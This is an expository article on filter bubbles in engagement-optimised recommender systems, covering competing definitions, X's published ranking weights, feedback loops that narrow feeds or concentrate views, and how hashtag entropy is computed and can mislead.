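# Filter bubbles and topical diversity in engagement-optimised recommender systems: hashtag entropy, view inequality and the evidence

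## What the filter-bubble claim says and what would have to be measured

A filter bubble is a personalised information diet that is narrower than it would be without the personalisation. The term comes from a debate about recommender systems, the software that picks a few items for each person from a stock too large to look through. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) counts as recommenders all algorithms that suggest items or offer solutions based on users' preferences or requests, which includes Amazon's product suggestions and Google Maps' routes as well as TikTok's videos. Critics say that such systems narrow what each person sees. Many also make a separate complaint, that the systems concentrate attention on a few hits.

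On a social network or a video app, the recommender produces a feed, the ordered stream of posts that a user scrolls through. Each appearance of a post on someone's screen is an impression. An impression counts as a view if the user watches the post for at least the minimum time set by the platform. Platforms set different minimums, so their view counts may not be comparable. A hashtag is a label, such as #cooking, that the person posting attaches so that others can find the post. Posters can attach ten hashtags or none, and can use a popular one that has nothing to do with the post. Engagement means the user actions that the platform can record, chiefly watching, clicking, liking and sharing. Engagement optimisation means ranking items by the predicted chance or amount of engagement.

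### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The worry that personalisation will narrow what people read predates engagement-optimised recommender systems. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined a newspaper compiled by computer for a single reader, which he called The Daily Me. Extracts in Elon University's database of early internet predictions also describe a Daily Us, for Sunday afternoons when people would rather come across things they never knew interested them. Readers would control how narrow their paper became, using a knob to turn personalisation up or down and a slider to move political stories from left to right.

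Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, took up the same image as a warning. In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), he argued that a diverse society needs media that expose people to material they would not have chosen in advance and give most citizens some experiences in common. The city newspaper and the evening news had done both. Sunstein mostly had deliberate filtering in mind. His examples included services that let listeners build their own radio station or viewers pick the subjects for a personal newscast, though another example, the TiVo television recorder, already learned its owner's tastes and suggested programmes.

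Eli Pariser, an activist from the campaign group MoveOn.org, blamed the platform rather than the reader. He argued in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* that companies such as Google and Facebook do the filtering, and that users mostly don't see it happen. In an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described the bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". He complained that the things people are likely to click on (sex, gossip, matters close to home) differ from the things they need to know. Few people clicked on Afghanistan, he said, but they needed to hear about it because there was a war on.

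The book opens with an anecdote from the spring of 2010, when oil was still pouring from the Deepwater Horizon well. Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP", and one got investment information while the other got news of the spill. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, complains that Pariser never gets much beyond anecdotes to a clear definition. The BP story illustrates the problem, because it shows that the two friends received different results but not that either friend's results were narrower than an unpersonalised search would have given her. Results that form a "unique universe of information", another of Pariser's phrases, could still be very wide-ranging.

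### Four terms that writers run together

Selective exposure, the oldest of the related ideas, means that people choose what suits them, which requires no algorithm. The Reuters Institute's *The truth behind filter bubbles* distinguishes this self-selected personalisation from preselected personalisation. Someone who follows only chess accounts has self-selected. If another user watches two chess clips and the app then drops everything else from her feed, the app has preselected. Real cases mix the two, since she chose to watch the clips, but the filter-bubble claim is about the app's contribution.

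*Understanding the Information Cocoon* (Wang, Huang and Sang, 2025) describes an echo chamber as a community whose members share a stance and keep reinforcing it among themselves, whereas a filter bubble can hold one person. Bruns instead says that an echo chamber forms when people choose to connect mainly with each other, by following or friending, and a filter bubble forms when they choose to communicate mainly with each other, in comments and mentions. Both of Bruns's definitions depend on users' choices and leave out the recommender, so a study that looked for filter bubbles in his sense and found none would do little to weaken Pariser's claim that the algorithm is to blame.

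The phrase "information cocoon" is Sunstein's. In an interview published by Harvard Law School, he said that freedom of choice can lead people to sort themselves into echo chambers or information cocoons. Chinese researchers have since made it a common name for a feed that narrows through repeated feedback between user and recommender. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, give the standard picture. A user watches several anime clips, and the system infers a stronger taste for anime and recommends more of it. The user then clicks on more anime, and after some rounds travel and science have faded from the feed. Wang and colleagues use the term even more loosely, for homogenised information from any mixture of causes.

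Even researchers who all use the term "filter bubble" study different things. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, reviewed 40 empirical studies and found that some examined the recommender's output, some examined what users clicked or watched, and others examined what users came to prefer. Two teams can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "the filter bubble" without disagreeing about any fact.

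### The claim in four parts

Michiels, Leysen and colleagues (2022), in *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?*, set out to supply a definition that researchers could test. It is one of five that Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, put side by side to show how badly the definitions clash: "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time". The fall can be in any kind of diversity, but it has to come from decisions by those with a stake in the recommendations. That is much tighter than Pariser's universe. It still leaves out part of what worried him, and the full popular claim comes apart into four:

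1. Each user sees fewer topics than he or she would under a stated baseline.
2. The algorithm causes the narrowing, and the user's own choices do not account for it.
3. The narrowing grows with time.
4. The narrowing damages what people know or think.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The claim that a recommender shows people "fewer topics" can only be tested against a stated baseline. Among the studies that Albert and colleagues coded, one simulated chronological and popularity-based feeds, another compared a browser tab full of recommendations with a blank one, and a third compared users who followed recommendations with users who ignored them. The choice of baseline can change the result, because baselines differ in breadth. A chronological feed of followed accounts already reflects the user's tastes and may be narrow to begin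 with. A popularity list is the same for everybody, so its breadth is that of mass taste. A random draw from everything on the platform is about as broad as the platform itself, though most people would find it unusable. The same personalised feed could be narrower than the random draw and broader than the chronological one.

Michiels and colleagues define a filter bubble against another baseline, the user's own past. By that test, a feed that is narrow on the first day and stays exactly as narrow is not a bubble, though it may be much narrower than an unpersonalised feed. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) models why people's consumption can become more uniform over time even without recommendations. A decline in diversity among people with a recommender is therefore weak evidence that the recommender caused it, unless they are compared with people who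 lack one.

The causal part of the claim also needs that second line. Suppose the chess fan's viewing is 90 per cent chess under a personalised feed and 70 per cent chess under a neutral one (the figures are invented). The algorithm accounts for the 20-point difference, and her own taste explains much of the rest. Nobody can work out that split from her viewing history alone. Stray and colleagues say more generally that researchers cannot use observational data to separate the contribution of user behaviour from that of the algorithm.

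Testing whether feeds narrow over time requires repeated measurement. The usual mechanism is a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the next recommendations. But Stray and colleagues point out that this loop does not reduce diversity indefinitely, because a platform may include a step that keeps feeds from becoming too uniform, people have limited time, and their friends and family still talk to them. So it matters how low diversity settles and how long that takes, and a study that stops after a week may record only the start of the decline.

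Counting topics cannot measure harm. Stray and colleagues insist that a narrower feed is of interest only if it changes people's beliefs, opinions, preferences or emotions, and they note that many studies simply assume it does. On Pariser's view, ignorance would count as harm too, since someone who never hears of a war has lost something even if their opinions stay the same. To measure either kind of harm, a researcher has to ask people what they know or believe. Some narrowness is harmless. Bruns mentions hobbyists separated by long distances and members of vulnerable minorities who support one another online, and *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) argues that filter bubbles are not a problem in themselves, though they can leave people without common ground. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) likewise separates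 the question of how personalised media are from the "even harder" questions about long-term effects.

### Separate bubbles and shared hits

The complaint that a few hits draw most of the views is nearly the reverse of the complaint about filter bubbles. If a thousand users each watch a different niche, every feed is narrow, no two are alike, and views are spread evenly over a thousand subjects. If the same users all watch the same ten hits on ten different subjects, each feed is ten times as broad, but all the views go to ten videos. The Gini index of views, a standard measure of inequality, would be low in the first case and close to its maximum in the second. Only the second case provides the common experiences Sunstein wants.

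Pappalardo and colleagues therefore classify filter bubbles as effects on individuals, and concentration and inequality as effects on the whole system. Writers on cocoons tend to treat the two together. Yang and colleagues list three symptoms of a cocoon: each user's range narrows, different users receive increasingly similar recommendations, and exposure concentrates on a smaller part of the catalogue. All three can occur together if all users move towards the same small part of the catalogue. In Pariser's picture of private universes, though, each user's range narrows while different users' recommendations become less similar.

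Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, tried to put this into numbers. They place every item on a line of genres. For each user *j* they take the mean genre of the items consumed, μⱼ, and the variance of those genres, σⱼ². Inter-user diversity is the variance of the means across users, Var(μⱼ), and it is large when different people consume different things. Intra-user diversity is the average of the individual variances, E(σⱼ²), and it is large when each person ranges widely. From these they build two indices:

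filter bubble effect = Var(μⱼ) / E(σⱼ²)

homogeneity = 1 / √( Var(μⱼ)² + E(σⱼ²)² )

Two imaginary users who watch two videos each, on a genre line from 0 to 10, are enough to see how the indices behave.

| What the two users watch | Inter-user diversity | Intra-user diversity | Filter bubble effect | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One watches 1 and 3, the other 7 and 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
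| Both watch 1 and 9 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Both watch 4 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The filter bubble effect is high for the separate niches and zero for the shared videos, as it should be. But it is also zero for the users who both watch 4 and 6, even though each one's viewing is exactly as narrow as a niche viewer's. This happens because the ratio is zero whenever users resemble one another. Oddly, the homogeneity index is lower for two people with identical, wide-ranging viewing than for two people with nothing in common. The two diversity measures used to build these indices are more informative than either index.

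### Posted, shown, consumed, shared

Measured diversity can also depend on whether a researcher counts the topics people post, see, watch or share. Suppose people post about hundreds of topics on a platform in a given week. One user's feed shows her twelve of them, she watches videos on three, and she forwards videos on only one to friends. A researcher could truthfully report her diversity as twelve, three or one.

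The ranking and the accounts she follows produce the drop from hundreds to twelve. The drop from twelve to three comes mostly from her own choices, which is selective exposure in the plain sense. What she shares also depends on what she is happy to have others see her share. Pariser's charge and the definition from Michiels and colleagues both concern exposure, meaning what the platform shows, while Anwar and colleagues state that they measure consumption. A study can easily measure at one point and wrongly draw its conclusion about another, because outsiders can often collect public posts but the company holds the record of impressions. Hashtags gathered from public posts describe the supply of content but don't show who saw it.

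The supply of posts is not a neutral baseline either. Stray and colleagues observe that creators have an incentive to make more of whatever the recommender rewards with attention, which changes the supply it draws on. If every cook on a platform switches to ten-second recipes because those get views, a feed full of ten-second recipes will match the supply.

### Topics and viewpoints

Sunstein wrote of people limiting themselves to "topics and points of view" of their own choosing, but the range of topics in a feed can vary independently of the range of viewpoints. A feed solely about tax policy, argued from every side, has little topical diversity but many viewpoints, while a feed of sport, cooking, science and politics may cover many topics even if every political post favours one party. The definition from Michiels and colleagues allows a fall in any dimension of diversity, so a feed that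 lost topics while gaining viewpoints would count as a bubble in topics but not in viewpoints. Average slant doesn't measure viewpoint diversity either, because a feed with a neutral average may consist entirely of centrist posts or of equal parts far left and far right. This is one reason Stray and colleagues want slant and diversity kept separate.

Hashtags track topics only roughly. Bruns mentions #MAGA and #resist as tags that attract diametrically opposed camps in American politics. Hashtag entropy, which measures how evenly posts spread over their labels, counts these as two different labels, just as it does #cooking and #football. If both camps argued under a single #election tag, their posts would count as one topic. A user could therefore stop seeing posts from the other side altogether with no change in her hashtag entropy, while a feed that had shrunk to chess would have very low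 entropy but no political slant.

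## How ranking for engagement can narrow feeds and concentrate views

A feed can narrow to one topic, such as chess, without anyone at the platform intending it, if the ranking favours what each user is likely to engage with and then learns from the result. X (formerly Twitter) offers the clearest view of how this works. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) describe it as the first very large platform to publish its recommender code at this level of detail. They examined a 2025 version, and X has since published newer code for its For You feed, including a release on 13 August 2026 that added the working weights.

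### How a post reaches the screen

Candidate retrieval comes first, cutting all the platform's posts down to a pool small enough to rank. According to the documentation that X (2026) published in May, the pool has two main sources. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches everyone else's posts. Phoenix turns the user's features and engagement history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, makes an embedding for every post, and picks the posts whose embeddings best match the user's. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen. Retrieval can narrow a feed before any ranking happens, because later steps can't add a topic that is missing from the pool.

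X then predicts engagement with a neural network adapted from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. The network uses the user's history to estimate the chance that they will like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it, block its author and so on. It scores each post independently of the others, which lets X store and reuse the scores. As a result, the fifth chess post in a batch gets the same score it would get if it were the only one.

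Platforms predict engagement because they can measure it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has a good way to trace advertising revenue or long-term satisfaction to the choice of a single post, whereas platforms can see immediately whether users react to it. The type of reaction a platform ranks by also affects what appears on the site. YouTube ranked by clicks until 2012, which filled the site with lurid thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time.

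X combines its predictions into one score by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Antipov (2026) lists the August weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). Four of them are enough to score two posts using invented probabilities.

| Action | Weight | Post A: chance | Post A: points | Post B: chance | Post B: points |
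|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Share by copied link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00005 | −0.012 | 0.00005 | −0.012 |
| Total | | | 0.128 | | 0.108 |

Post A ranks higher with half as many expected likes. X's developers explained that the weight on reports is so large because a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so a smaller weight would have no effect. Li and Gao note in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) that X has kept this additive form since its first release in 2023, but has cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5. They object to the additive form itself, because a post with enough predicted likes can rank highly without any replies.

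After scoring posts, X re-ranks them. It marks down repeated posts by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, the third keeps 43.75 per cent, and later ones fall towards a floor of 25 per cent. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. Finally, it picks a set of posts that score well without resembling one another too closely. The setting that controls this balance ranges from 0, where only variety counts, to 1, where only the score counts, and is 0.65 in the August code.

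Finally, X logs what the user does. It adds her latest likes and replies to the history that the network uses as input for later requests, so her feed can change the same day. More slowly, X retrains the network on the accumulated records of many users. Both processes depend on a very incomplete log, because no platform can record how she would have reacted to a post she never saw.

All these settings are a snapshot, because platforms change their weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned of this about the 2023 release, and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes in October 2026. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code that runs. In the 2025 version, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where live code depended on a model, service, list or setting that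 X had left out.

### Why the best topic takes the whole feed

Suppose a platform divides one user's feed among three topics. She engages with 30 per cent of the chess posts she sees, 25 per cent of the cooking posts and 20 per cent of the travel posts. If topic *i* gets a share pᵢ of the feed and has an engagement rate rᵢ, average engagement per post is Σ pᵢrᵢ. An equal split gives an average of 0.25. Moving one per cent of the feed from travel to chess adds 0.001, and moving the next one per cent adds the same. Because chess has the highest engagement rate, a platform that maximises engagement would fill the whole feed with it, raising the average to 0.30.

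Economists call this a corner solution. The size of her preference does not affect the outcome, so cooking would still have vanished from her feed even if she had engaged with 29.9 per cent of cooking posts.

A platform that wants a mixture has to put some value on variety. One way is to add a bonus for entropy, which is zero when one topic has the whole feed and highest when all topics have equal shares. The platform then maximises

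Σ pᵢrᵢ − L Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where L is the amount of engagement it will give up for one unit of entropy. At the best split, shifting a sliver of the feed from one topic to another gains nothing, so rᵢ − L(ln pᵢ + 1) must be equal for all topics. Solving for the shares gives

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/L) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/L)

With L = 0.05, the exponents are 6, 5 and 4, so each topic gets about 2.7 times the share of the next one down. The table shows the effect of raising L, with entropy converted to bits.

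| L | Chess | Cooking | Travel | Entropy (bits) | Engagement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 7.1% |
| 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.56 | 13.9% |
| Very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 | 16.7% |

Adding the first 0.44 bits of variety reduces engagement by only 1.5 per cent, but going from 1.20 to 1.56 bits reduces it by nearly another 7 per cent.

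### What a diversity requirement costs on a network

On a social network the platform controls only part of the feed, because users also see what the accounts they follow repost. In *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media*, Baumann, Halpern and colleagues (2024) calculated how much engagement a platform loses by making feeds more varied in that setting. In their model, tweets fall into T types, and each user has a fixed probability of retweeting each type. At every step the platform can add up to one unit of tweets to each user's feed, and users' retweets appear in their followers' feeds. Engagement is the expected number of retweets once the flow of tweets reaches a steady state.

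The best policy for engagement is again a corner solution, in which the platform allocates a user's whole unit to the one type that produces the most retweets across the network. That type may not be her own favourite, because retweets further down the chain also count.

Baumann and colleagues then require that every user see at least an amount δ of every type. A platform can always meet the requirement by setting aside δ for each of the other T − 1 types, so it never has to lose more than a fraction (T − 1)δ of its engagement. Their main theorem gives a better bound. If every user's average retweet probability is at least α, and no probability exceeds β, the loss is at most

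Tδ(1 − α/β)

or (T − 1)δ if that is smaller. For the chess fan, with δ = 0.1, α = 0.25 and β = 0.30, the simple bound is 20 per cent and the better one 5 per cent. She would in fact cost the platform exactly 5 per cent, because a feed of 80 per cent chess and 10 per cent each of cooking and travel earns 0.285 instead of 0.30. Variety costs little when people like most topics nearly as much as their favourite. It costs a lot when they care about only one thing.

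To see which case is more realistic, the team estimated retweet probabilities from tweets about abortion and gun control in June and July 2016. They grouped hashtags that appeared together into four types for abortion and five for gun control. For abortion, a 5 per cent loss of engagement allowed a δ of about 0.03. A 10 per cent loss allowed about 0.07, little more than a quarter of the 0.25 that an even split of the platform's unit would guarantee. For gun control, a 10 per cent loss allowed about 0.04, compared with 0.20 for an even split.

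These losses in engagement are roughly half of what the simple bound allows, which is 9 per cent for a δ of 0.03 on abortion, but they aren't trivial for a business that depends on engagement. The tradeoff improved when the team multiplied the retweet probabilities by up to 30, though no users in the data retweet at such rates. All the types also come from within one political argument, so the loss from adding football to a cook's feed could be quite different.

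### What keeps a feed away from the corner

The chess fan's all-chess feed depends on the assumption that she never tires of chess. Suppose her engagement with each topic falls as its share grows, from rᵢ to rᵢ − 0.1pᵢ. An all-chess feed then averages only 0.20 engagements per post. The best split is about 58 per cent chess, 33 per cent cooking and 8 per cent travel, which yields 0.229, or 15 per cent more. A platform maximising only engagement would choose this mixture if it could measure her boredom. X's network can detect boredom from her recent history, but it can't account for other chess posts in the same batch because it scores each candidate separately. The re-ranking step therefore has to handle repetition within the batch.

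Posts on one topic also vary in quality. Because a platform ranks individual posts, an excellent cooking post can rank above a mediocre chess post even for a chess fan. The sooner good chess posts run out, the more this broadens the fan's feed.

Uncertain predictions have a similar effect. If the platform's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, it will occasionally rank cooking above chess by mistake. When the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale L, and each slot goes to the topic with the highest estimate, the topics get exactly the exp(r/L) shares that the entropy bonus produces. A feed may therefore be varied because the platform's predictions are noisy, rather than because the platform values variety. In that case, a better model would narrow the feed.

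Persistent errors do the opposite. If a platform underestimates her interest in travel, it shows hardly any travel posts and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. The usual remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing posts whose appeal is unknown. If the platform filled a tenth of the feed at random from the three topics, the feed would be 93 per cent chess and about 3 per cent each of the other two. Its entropy would be 0.42 bits and engagement would fall by 1.7 per cent, close to the result of the entropy bonus with L = 0.02. But the platform explores to learn her tastes, and it may explore less once it is confident about them.

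Diversity rules in re-ranking reduce only the kinds of repetition they cover. X's penalty for repeated authors doesn't affect eight chess posts by eight different people. Its check for similar posts could reduce that repetition, and the 0.65 setting has much the same role as L. How much topical breadth the check adds depends on what the system treats as similar and how many non-chess posts it retrieved.

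### The preference loop

So far we have assumed that the platform has the user's engagement rates from the start. In practice it has to estimate them from her clicks, which starts the feedback loop behind information cocoons. We call this the preference loop because it works through the platform's model of her tastes.

One topic can come to fill almost the whole feed even if the platform never tries to maximise anything. Suppose the platform starts by giving every topic an equal share, then sets each topic's share in proportion to the clicks it drew in the previous round. Chess draws more clicks per post than the other topics, so it gets more posts, which draw still more clicks. After n rounds the shares are proportional to rᵢⁿ, where rᵢ is topic i's clicks per post. Chess has 65 per cent of the feed after five rounds and 97 per cent after twenty, though the user's tastes haven't changed.

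The error is counting clicks without adjusting for how often each topic appeared. A platform can correct this by using click rates, and X does predict probabilities for each post. But its network also takes her engagement history as input, and that history fills up with chess partly because X showed her chess.

Clicks also tend to be less diverse than feeds. In the news logs that *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examined, the leading category made up 37 per cent of recommendations but 69 per cent of clicks. Part of the gap in diversity comes from sample size, since people click on far fewer articles than they see. Even so, a recommender that learns only from clicks is learning from less diverse data than the feeds it produced.

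Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), added the possibility that users' tastes change. They represent a user's interest in item *a* at time *t* by a number μₜ(a), which is high if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. Seeing the item can raise or lower this number. They call the process degenerate if her interests can drift arbitrarily far from where they began. It is weakly degenerate if her interests keep reaching new distances but can return in between, and strongly degenerate if they move away permanently.

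Their theorems show how little this takes. For weak degeneracy, it is enough that above some level her interest always has some chance of rising further, and below that level some chance of falling further, as long as she keeps seeing the item. Strong degeneracy also requires that single steps be limited in size and that, far from the middle, the average step point outwards by at least some fixed amount. A simple version makes the dividing line visible:

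μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

If k is 0.1 and b is zero, interest grows by a tenth with each exposure and doubles about every seven exposures. If k is −0.1 and b is 0.05, interest settles at 0.5 wherever it starts, roughly as it would for someone with a steady but limited appetite for chess. Interest settles for any k between −2 and 0. Whether it settles therefore depends on the user's psychology, and the recommender can only speed up or slow down a drift she is already prone to.

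Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items, showing her five items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item raised her interest in it by a set amount, and not clicking lowered it by the same amount. For about half the items the amount was negative, so clicking reduced her interest. All the systems that learned her tastes or were given them soon narrowed to the five items that reinforced her interest most. Random selection also made her interests drift, but far more slowly.

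The user's interests drifted faster under a perfectly accurate recommender than under two standard learning algorithms that had to explore. Adding a little noise to the accurate recommender sped up the drift, because it led to items that were even more reinforcing than those already being shown. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. The most reliable remedy combined exploration with a steady supply of new items. When the pool grew by five items a step, the same number the user saw at each step, the runaway drift stopped under both learning algorithms but continued under the perfectly accurate recommender.

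Jiang and colleagues' term "degenerate" is broader than "filter bubble", since it also includes a user who grows ever fonder of everything. Their model has a single user, so it leaves out the process that turns some videos into hits.

### The popularity loop

In the popularity loop, early views give a post more exposure, which brings more views. Staged promotion is the clearest form, in which the platform shows a new video to a small group and then to a larger one only if the first group responds well.

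Luck alone can make view counts very unequal. In a simple example, 1,000 equally good videos each have a 10 per cent chance of a like from any viewer. The platform shows each video to 100 people and promotes those with at least 13 likes to another 10,000. About one video in five will get at least 13 likes by chance, and those videos end up with 96 per cent of all views.

On real platforms, views are unevenly spread even among videos by the same creator. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a 2022 study in which the top fifth of an account's videos drew 76 per cent of its views on TikTok and 73 per cent on YouTube. On TikTok, an account's most-watched video had on average 64 times as many views as its median video. Narayanan's impression is that this inequality grows as posts spread more through the algorithm and less through subscriptions or sharing. Some of the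 gap must also reflect differences in quality, but view counts don't distinguish the effect of quality from that of early luck.

X's code partly offsets this loop. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. This gives an unknown author a first audience, but the loop still affects posts that catch on.

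The preference loop narrows individual feeds because it compares topics separately for each person. A chess fan sees more chess and a cook sees more cooking, so their views go to different videos. The popularity loop adds up everybody's reactions to each video, so it can send the same video to both of them. It would concentrate views even on a platform that had no information about individual users, and it need not narrow anyone's feed, because hits can come from many topics. The loops can also work together. If a platform first tests each video on some fans of its topic and then promotes the most successful ones to the rest, every niche gets its own hits, and feeds narrow while views concentrate.

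Because one feedback loop acts on people and the other on items, a remedy aimed at individuals may do little about concentration. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) simulated recommendations of places to visit in Boston. Boosting less popular venues equally for everyone reduced the number that disappeared, but made the recommendations somewhat less accurate. Matching the boost to each person's past taste for such venues did much less; its effects ranged from an 8.7 per cent reduction in disappearances to a 0.9 per cent increase.

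## Hashtag entropy: how topical breadth is computed

The formula for hashtag entropy comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. If hashtag *i* has a share pᵢ of the total, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the result is in bits. Suppose half the hashtags in a user's feed are #chess, a quarter are #cooking, and #travel and #football have an eighth each. The base-2 logarithms of these shares are −1, −2, −3 and −3, so

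H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

The maximum for K hashtags, when all have equal shares, is log₂ K, which is 2 bits here.

Entropy is easier to interpret when converted from bits into the effective number of topics, 2^H, which is the number of equally common topics that would give the same entropy. For this feed it is about 3.4. The conversion also makes differences easier to judge. For example, a fall from 4.5 bits to 3.5 halves the effective number of topics from about 23 to 11.

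Some researchers use natural logarithms instead, which give entropy in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the example feed's entropy is 1.21 nats, and the effective number of topics is e^H. Mistaking the 1.21 for bits would give 2.3 effective topics instead of 3.4.

Dividing H by its maximum, log₂ K, gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.875 for the example. *Does Offline Political Segregation Affect the Filter Bubble?* (2014) applied it to the political categories of tweets that Dutch and Turkish users received and passed on. K should be the number of topics available, not the number in one user's feed. Otherwise, a feed split evenly between two topics would score 1, the same as one split evenly among fifty. If the platform had 21 topics instead of four, the example feed would score only 0.40.

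### Choices that change the answer

Hashtag entropy depends on whether a researcher counts posts, impressions, views or shares. Suppose creators post equally often about ten topics. The entropy of posts is 3.32 bits, or ten effective topics. If dance then draws 55 per cent of the views and the other nine topics draw 5 per cent each, the entropy of views is 2.42 bits, or 5.3 effective topics. Entropy also depends on whether the researcher counts these for one user, which gives individual diversity, or for all users together, which gives pooled diversity.

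Papers don't always distinguish between these. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) calculates the entropy of the categories that users watched but describes it as a measure of what they were exposed to. In *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a hashtag entropy of about 4.47 bits for a simulated video app without stating which events they counted.

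The same pattern of hashtag use can give low or high entropy, depending on how the probabilities are defined. *An entropic analisis of social demonstrations* (2024) calculated hourly entropy on Twitter under four definitions. Under one of them, entropy is low when about the same number of users posted each hashtag. If pᵢ were instead each hashtag's share of users, the same situation would give the maximum entropy.

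Videos with several hashtags raise another problem, because the entropy depends on how the hashtags are counted. Suppose a feed has two videos, one tagged #chess and the other tagged #cooking, #recipe, #food and #pasta. Counting every hashtag once gives five equal shares and 2.32 bits. Giving each video equal weight, split evenly among its hashtags, gives #chess a half and the others an eighth each, for 2 bits. A person who labelled the videos "chess" and "cooking" would get 1 bit. Counting every hashtag once also gives the most weight to whoever adds the most hashtags. *Synchronization between media followers and political supporters during an election process* (2025) limits a related distortion by counting the unique users of each hashtag, so an account that posts the same hashtag 500 times in a week counts once.

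A changing feed looks broader when entropy is computed over a longer window. A user who sees only chess one week and only cooking the next has an entropy of zero in each week but 1 bit over the fortnight. Both figures are correct, but the first measures breadth within a single week and the second measures breadth across the two weeks combined.

Finer labels also raise entropy. If an analyst splits each topic in the example feed into four equally common subtopics, H rises by exactly 2 bits, from 1.75 to 3.75, and the effective number rises from 3.4 to 13.5. Even the normalised figure rises, from 0.875 to 0.94. In general, the entropy of the fine labels equals the entropy of the broad labels plus the average entropy within each broad label. A feed that covers eight sports equally has zero entropy when labelled by broad category and 3 bits when labelled by sport. The videos in Zhang and colleagues'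 simulation belong to 12 broad types, such as dance and comedy. Twelve types could give at most 3.58 bits, so their 4.47 bits must reflect finer labels.

### Hashtags as labels for topics

Nobody controls what a hashtag means or who uses it, so one topic can have many hashtags. Weng and Menczer (2014), in *Topicality and Social Impact*, list #followback, #followfriday, #ff, #teamfollowback and #tfb, which all make roughly the same request to follow someone. To merge such synonyms, they linked hashtags that appeared together in at least three tweets and were used by at least three people, then used an algorithm to find densely connected groups. This reduced nearly a million hashtags to 37,067 topic clusters.

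They illustrate the difference with two Twitter users who each used ten different hashtags, 20 times in total. User A's hashtags were almost all about gaining followers, while user B's concerned films, books, Australia and horoscopes.

| | Entropy by hashtag | Entropy by topic cluster |
|---|---|---|
| User A | 3.18 bits | 0.29 bits |
| User B | 2.82 bits | 2.36 bits |

A looks more diverse than B when measured by raw hashtag, but when measured by cluster, A has 1.2 effective topics and B has 5.1. Misspellings have the same effect as synonyms. For example, *It took me almost 30 minutes to practice this* (2020), a study of a TikTok dance challenge, found #distansdance alongside #distancedance.

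Other hashtags have no topic at all. *Slapping Cats, Bopping Heads, and Oreo Shakes* (2021) found that #fyp and #foryou, which refer to TikTok's For You page, were the most frequent in its sample. Creators add them in the belief that they influence the recommender. Suppose every video carries #fyp and one genuine topic hashtag. Half of all hashtags are then #fyp, and measured entropy becomes

1 + H/2

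where H is the entropy of the genuine hashtags. A feed of nothing but chess rises from 0 bits to 1, and a broad feed falls from 4 bits to 3. Generic hashtags can therefore make narrow feeds look broader and broad feeds look narrower, so a researcher comparing the two would find half the true difference.

Removing known generic hashtags fixes most of this, and is especially important if the researcher weights hashtags by views. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) found that about 15 per cent of videos had at least one hashtag meant to make them go viral, and that those videos had significantly more views than the rest.

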